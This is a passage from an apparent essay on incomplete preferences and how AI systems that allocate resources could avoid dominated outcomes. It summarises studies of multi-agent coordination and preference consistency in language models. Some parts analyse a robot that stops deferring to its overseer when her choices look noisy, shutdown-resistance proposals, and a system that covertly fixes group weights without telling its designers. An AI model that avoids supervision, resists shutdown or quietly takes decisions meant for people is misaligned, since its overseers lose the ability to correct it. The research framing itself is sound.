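Lederman responds with a theory that keeps negative dominance and drops independence. Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance, using the example of a job offer. One package pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone who values money and time linearly should prefer the certain package, because it offers more of both than the alternative does on average, even if they cannot rank it against either of the two packages they might get from the alternative.

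Repetition strengthens the case against negative dominance. Suppose the planner turns down a thousand independent flips between (4, −3) and (−3, 4), one by one, because neither result is better than no change. If it had accepted them all, the chance that both groups gained would have been above 99.99 percent. Negative dominance allows the planner to prefer taking all thousand flips together, but the planner can act on that preference only if it expects all of them.

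Tarsney and colleagues likewise think that someone who accepts gaps should most naturally give up negative dominance, especially if a gap is indeterminacy between complete rankings. The drawback is that an agent may no longer always defer to the preferences it would have once it knew the result. Francis and Gustafsson doubt that an agent should always defer in this way. If an agent bets on a coin toss that decides whether it gets A+ or A, it knows it will care afterwards which side it bet on, but it should be indifferent between the sides beforehand.

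A planner whose choices have narrowed to one weight may still be unable to rank some risky allocations. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer 2026) compares a guaranteed (1/2, 1/2) with a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At a weight of 1/2, both score 1/2 however the coin lands, but a planner may still mind that the flip gives one group everything. Whitmeyer proves that, for a natural class of attitudes to risk, evaluating a risky allocation means averaging over many sets of welfare weights. Choices among riskless allocations reveal only the mean of those weights, so the planner needs a further rule to rank risky ones, such as comparing them by expected score.

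### The group favoured first

Gaps in the ranking close fastest when benefits add up for the same people. In the two-grant example, a planner that discards weights as it goes and arbitrarily starts with (0, 2) must end with (0, 5), which gives group 1 nothing. It can no longer reach (3, 3).

A simple model shows how quickly this happens. Suppose each choice is between a benefit for one group and a benefit for the other, and the weight at which the two tie falls at random within the planner's original range. The planner flips a coin whenever its remaining weights permit either option. After n choices, the ties have cut the original range into n + 1 pieces, one of which is the planner's remaining range. Each coin flip is as likely to keep the shorter side as the longer one, so the remaining range is on average 1/(n + 1) of the original, which is also the chance that the next choice is still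 open. Of a hundred choices that the original ranking left open, on average about five are still open when the planner reaches them.

Those few picks also tend to push the weight towards one end of the range. When a tie splits the range near its edge, a coin flip is as likely to leave the planner with the short piece as with the long one. In the long run, the weight settles in the lowest or highest quarter of the range two times out of three, compared with half the time if the planner had drawn it at random.

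Someone who controls the order of choices can exploit this. To favour group 2, they can first offer a choice between (66, 0) and (0, 34), which tie at a weight of 0.34. If the coin flip goes to group 2, the planner keeps only weights from 1/3 to 0.34. If it goes to group 1, the person controlling the order offers (65, 0) or (0, 35), and so on. After five such offers, there is a 97 percent chance that the planner's weight is 0.38 or less. The units can be so small that the early grants don't matter to anyone.

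When there are two groups and many small grants, a planner that only avoids dominated totals has little more freedom than one that discards weights. As the weight rises, the best total changes by one switched grant at a time. An undominated total must lie between two neighbouring best totals, so at some weight its score is below the highest possible by less than one grant can add. A planner that makes a thousand small grants without ending in a dominated total has therefore acted almost exactly as though it had a single weight.

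*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, defends a similar pattern in individuals. It separates a theory of preferences from a theory of how to implement them, and argues that "coherently arbitrary" policies, in which later choices are consistent with an arbitrary start, can implement incomplete preferences well. On this view, the planner's ranking is still incomplete, and consistency is only a way of acting on it. That may be a full account for someone trading apples for oranges, but Group 1 can also complain that the arbitrary start decided how much its members would receive for years afterwards.

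Choosing a weight openly seems better than arriving at one this way. People can argue about a proposed weight before they know which grants it will decide, and nobody can influence it by rearranging the agenda. A weight of 1/2 would also have led to (3, 3). The objection that naming a weight claims a precision the planner lacks also applies to narrowing, because a planner that narrows its weights soon acts with the same precision and has given no reason for the figure. A planner that cannot defend any particular weight can draw one by public lottery before the first grant. Starting again each year with the full range of weights would share out the advantage, but the planner could then favour group 2 one year and group 1 the next, and end with (2, 2) again.

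A planner can also pick whichever allocation leaves it the wider range of weights. It would choose (3, 0) and then (0, 3), and (66, 0) over (0, 34). This slows the narrowing and tends to keep the weight away from the ends of the range. But a planner that follows this rule has nearly chosen a weight near the middle, and it could announce that weight to both groups before making any grants.

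## What an AI making many allocation decisions would need

An AI that divides grants, appointments or computing time among people is also a planner. Unlike the planner described so far, it may run in many copies at once, make thousands of choices a day, and remember none of them. Its designers could make its ranking complete by giving it a single weight, but several researchers think they should not.

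### Reasons to give an AI gaps

An AI has to learn what people want, but people may not have a complete ranking of the options. Developers often train language models by showing someone two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say they cannot compare the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that forcing a choice in this way can make a consistent person look error-prone, which weakens an AI's reason to accept that person's supervision.

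In their model, a robot serves one person and learns her preferences from her past choices. When the robot considers a change to the status quo, it can make the change, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either approves the change or switches the robot off. If she never errs and the robot is uncertain what she wants, deferring is always optimal. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain what she wants, deferring is never optimal, because asking her could only introduce errors.

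Now suppose that she never errs but cares about two groups and has no settled weight between them. When she has to choose, she uses whatever weight comes to mind, which varies from one occasion to the next. A robot that assumes she has a single score for each option will mistake this variation for random error. Benavoli and colleagues show that the size of the apparent error is proportional to |d1 − d2|, where d1 and d2 are the amounts by which one option beats the other for the first and second groups.

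Between A = (10, 5) and B = (5, 10), d1 is 5 and d2 is −5, so they differ by 10. Between A and A− = (9.5, 4.5), d1 and d2 are both 0.5, so they differ by zero. She always picks A over A−, but seems to choose between A and B almost at random. A robot that was sure of its estimate would conclude that it should stop asking her.

The remedy is to let the person report that she cannot rank two options, and to have the robot compare options on both scores at once. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, with these changes, deferring to a consistent person is never worse for the robot than acting alone, even if it is certain what she wants.

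But acting alone may be no worse than deferring, either. Suppose the status quo is A and the robot is considering B. If it defers, she keeps A, because B is not better. If it acts alone, it brings about B, which is not ranked against A. The Maximization Rule permits both, and a robot that acted alone twice could go from A to B and then to A−, which is worse than A. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot takes no action when it cannot rank its options. That prevents this loss, but it also keeps the robot from passing through B to reach A+ = (10.5, 5.5).

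People also disagree about how to weigh different groups, and a designer may not want an AI to take sides. Some years earlier, Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximize a single objective, and he explored partial orderings as an alternative. His argument used theorems from population ethics which show that no ranking of populations respects every strong moral intuition.

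Thornley wants gaps for a different purpose, to stop an AI from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers what it can achieve by running for longer has a reason to resist being switched off, so Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up too much. Researchers have trained agents in simple grid games to choose each available length of game equally often. One of these agents would play the shorter game half the time even if it brought one coin and the longer game brought a hundred. The objection has less force against the planner's gaps, because they close once one allocation improves enough, whereas a gap that prevents resistance to shutdown has to remain however large the improvement.

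### What each safeguard requires

The ways of avoiding a dominated outcome differ in how much the system has to remember and foresee:

| Safeguard | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed weight | None | None, unless choices affect later menus |
| Switching only to something better | What it holds now | None |
| Tracking forgone allocations | Every allocation it has turned down that still matters | Enough to avoid menus on which its record rules out everything |
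| Narrowing the weights | The weights that remain | None, unless choices affect later menus |
| Keeping to a plan | The plan | Every menu it might face |

An AI that uses a fixed weight needs no memory, but the weight has to stay the same when developers update the system. Suppose the old version uses a weight of 0.39 on group 1 and the new one uses 0.61. In the earlier example of two grants, the old version chooses (0, 2) over (3, 0), by a score of 1.22 to 1.17. The new version then chooses (2, 0) over (0, 3) by the same margin. The two choices total (2, 2), while the rejected options would have totaled (3, 3), even though each version had a complete ranking.

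A record of forgone allocations has to outlast the session in which the AI made its choice, and the AI has to read it before choosing again. Designers cannot assume that it will. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams of AI agents, each acting for a different user. In one setting the agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. When a team placed an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of cases, but had it in view at the time in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. Orders were much more likely to honour the request when the agent had it in view.

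Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases with a check that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1 percent of these cases with the check, compared with 45.5 percent in reruns without it. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 62.3 percent with the check and 30.3 percent without it. A record of forgone allocations would probably need a similar check.

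Narrowing keeps the record short. With many groups, the system has to solve a linear programme to check whether an option is still the best at some remaining weight, but ordinary software does this routinely.

Planning is the hardest to arrange for an AI that answers requests as they arrive. The system could plan ahead to some extent by collecting a day's requests and comparing whole sets of answers. That would rule out (2, 2) if both grants came up on the same day, but not otherwise. People would also wait longer for decisions.

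The computation can also be demanding. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, problems that required assigning goods or partners to people. The models' performance fell quickly as the problems grew, even when a solution was sure to exist. Newer models may do better, but a system can instead use well-known algorithms, which solve all of these problems efficiently.

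### Two copies that share no memory

If two copies of one system each make one of the two grants, copy 1 chooses between (3, 0) and (0, 2), and copy 2 chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 3). Neither copy can rank its options. If copy 1 picks (0, 2) and copy 2 picks (2, 0), the total is (2, 2), and neither copy can tell that anything has gone wrong.

It does not help that the copies are identical. If both pick whichever option comes first on the menu, the result depends on how someone happened to order two lists. The chance of a loss depends on the method they use, as the table shows for one pair of copies and for a thousand pairs that serve the same two groups:

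| How the copies choose | Chance that a pair reaches (2, 2) | Likely total for a thousand pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each flips a coin | 25% | About (2,500, 2,500) |
| Each draws its own weight from the range | 4% | About (2,800, 2,800) |
| All use one weight, drawn once | 0 | (3,000, 3,000), or else (5,000, 0) or (0, 5,000) |
| All use a weight of 1/2 | 0 | (3,000, 3,000) |

A single pair of copies that ends at (2, 2) may have been unlucky. But if a thousand pairs flip coins, both groups will almost certainly end up about a sixth worse off than they could have been.

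Drawing one weight for all the copies rules out a dominated total, but it carries a 40 percent chance that one of the groups gets nothing from any of the thousand pairs. Averaged over the draw, each group gets 2,800, less than the 3,000 it would get for certain at a weight of 1/2.

Tracking does not help the copies, because each starts with an empty record. They would need a shared log, and one copy would have to wait for the other's entry, which would limit what the waiting copy may do. Narrowing requires the same log and wait, though the entries are shorter.

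A plan works if it covers both menus and the system adopts it before splitting into copies. Without such a plan, copies that know each other's menus also need a common rule for choosing among undominated totals. Otherwise, copy 1 might aim for a total of (0, 5) and pick (0, 2), while copy 2 aims for (5, 0) and picks (2, 0). A rule that favours the group that would end up with less would lead them both to (3, 3). If the copies cannot know each other's menus, the simplest rule to give them is a common weight, which someone has to choose.

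A coordinator that makes both choices can avoid (2, 2) without permanently fixing a weight. But it has to receive every request, which may slow the system down, and it is still a single planner that needs memory from one day to the next.

But copies don't always do best by choosing alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents jobs to run on two simulated servers. In the final round of one test, nine jobs remained, and server A could take six and server B two. All nine agents received the same instructions and the same evidence that A was working again after a failure, and none could see what the others chose.

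Eight jobs could have finished, but four of the five models sent nearly every valid request to A and finished about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B and finished 4.88 on average. When all nine agents chose A, three jobs were rejected. Sending two of them to B would have let them finish without making any other agent worse off.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's instructions, without saying what it was for:

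| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever number it received. An allocation system may therefore need both kinds of number. Its copies should use the same number to set the weight between groups, but different numbers when they compete for a limited number of places.

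With eight agents choosing A, the ninth could have been certain of finishing by choosing B, so its choice of A was a mistake given what the others did. In the planner's example of two grants, by contrast, each copy's choice is defensible whatever the other copy does.

### Tests of language models' preferences

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter. On a scale where 1 means choices never cycle, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven scored between 0.957 and 1. Every model got a perfect score for dominance, meaning it preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.

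The test does not show whether the models' rankings have gaps. Buchanan and Foster count a model as complete if it answers with one of the letters on the menu, so a model that could not rank two portfolios but picked one anyway would still count as complete.

They did find that irrelevant details, such as an option's position or the presence of a third portfolio that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. This seldom reversed a choice unless the options were nearly tied, but close choices are where a small change of weight can do harm. A system that is supposed to use a fixed weight would do better to calculate the weighted sum in ordinary code than to rely on a model's judgement.

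Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistency. They had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with fifty items of each kind. The models saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

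Chawla and colleagues show that a single ranking with random noise cannot explain the pattern of such cycles. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicts the choices better, as if the model drew one of them each time it answered. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas, but describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took the equivalent of nearly five. This doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek-R1 has five sets of values, because describing its answers about half-lives, which have a right answer, also took about four.

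A system like this could end at A− even though all its rankings are complete and put A above A−. This would happen if it drew a ranking that favours group 2 for the first swap and one that favours group 1 for the second. But because Chawla and colleagues forced the models to choose, their results cannot show whether the models' rankings were incomplete or changed between choices.

Hosseini and colleagues did allow models to answer that a comparison was undetermined, but they asked about rankings they had supplied. They gave a model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person prefers. In some cases neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking did not determine the answer. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained twenty. They seldom mentioned that they were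 making an assumption.

This suggests that designers cannot create a gap in an AI's ranking just by leaving a pair of allocations out of its instructions. A model that always fills gaps with the same rule may avoid dominated outcomes, much as a fixed weight would, but it also ranks those pairs in a way that nobody chose, and the people affected may never find out.

### Models dividing scarce goods

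Paliskara and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on shared resources, with 77 scenarios in four settings. In one of them, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could message each other | 30% | 12% |
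| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Gaps in a ranking were probably not the main cause. The agents had different users to serve, and many did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. A lower total also does not mean that every user did worse, so these scores do not show that the results were Pareto-dominated.

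Another setting is closer to the case of two copies. Four agents had to get software fixes tested and merged before a release, but didn't have time for all of them. The teams achieved 81 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78 percent with Sonnet 5, while a coordinator achieved 92 and 93 percent. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team lead, who dropped the least important fix. Both models reached 97 percent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead, and so did Sonnet 5 agents once they were also told to drop the fix ranked last.

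A common order of priority works much as a common weight does, so this is some evidence that separate agents can do without a coordinator if they share a ranking. The evidence is limited, with only five runs of each of three scenarios.

### An experiment that would test for drift

None of these studies offers a model a series of swaps between allocations it cannot rank, so they don't show how often a model would move from A to B to A−. A two-stage experiment could measure this.

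In the first stage, the model would compare pairs of allocations and could answer that one is better, that they are equally good, or that it cannot rank them. The experimenters would present each pair several times, in both orders, and with slightly better and slightly worse versions of each allocation. If the model still could not rank the pair after these changes, they could treat the pair as a gap in its ranking rather than a tie.

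In the second stage, the model would start with A and receive an offer of B and then, if it accepted, an offer of A−. The experimenters would use only cases in which the model had ranked A above A− and ranked neither against B. They could compare several conditions:

- The model makes both choices in one session.
- It makes each choice in a new session, with no memory of the last.
- It sees both offers before it chooses.
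- It receives a list of the allocations it has turned down.
- It receives a single weight to apply.

About 250 runs per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a model that picks at random, and so ends at A− 25 percent of the time, from one that ends there 15 percent of the time. The experimenters should also offer A− directly in exchange for A, because a model that sometimes accepts this swap is making a simpler mistake. To test the case of two copies, they could assign one grant to each of two sessions and count how often the total is (2, 2).

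If a model ended at A− far less often when it had its first choice in memory, it would be tracking forgone allocations without instructions. If memory made no difference, designers would have to build in that safeguard themselves.

### Whether capable systems will avoid the loss anyway

The problem might disappear as AI improves, since a capable system should notice when it is about to end up with less than it could have kept, and developers have every reason to correct one that doesn't. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Adam Bales rejects a further inference that some people draw, that advanced AI will behave as if it had a complete ranking and maximized expected utility because only such an agent can avoid exploitation.

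Under Thornley's rules, a system that remembers its past choices or foresees later offers could become very good at avoiding dominated outcomes without completing its ranking. Wentworth responds that agents with incomplete rankings would gain by using contracts to fill the gaps, though that argument depends on how the agents trade.

Whether capable systems will avoid the loss probably depends on how people deploy them. Buchanan and Foster's results on dominance suggest that models already choose well when a dominating option is on the menu. A capable agent that handles a series of choices in one session, with all the offers in view, will probably choose well in the short tree too. But greater intelligence does not give one copy access to what another has just decided. In Ezaki and colleagues' test, all nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents chose the same server, even with moderate reasoning, until they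 received different numbers.

The pressure to correct these losses may also be weak. An exploited trading system loses its owner's money, so the owner will soon look for the cause. When an allocation system turns (3, 3) into (2, 2), the loss falls on the two groups it serves, and each decision looks reasonable on its own. To notice the loss, someone would have to add up the results and compare them with totals that the system never produced.

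A capable system could also avoid dominated outcomes by settling on a weight for each group without telling anyone. If the designers had left the ranking incomplete so that people could decide how to weigh the two groups, the system would have taken that decision from them. A check for dominated outcomes would not detect this, so the designers would have to test whether the system's choices between unranked allocations consistently favour one group.
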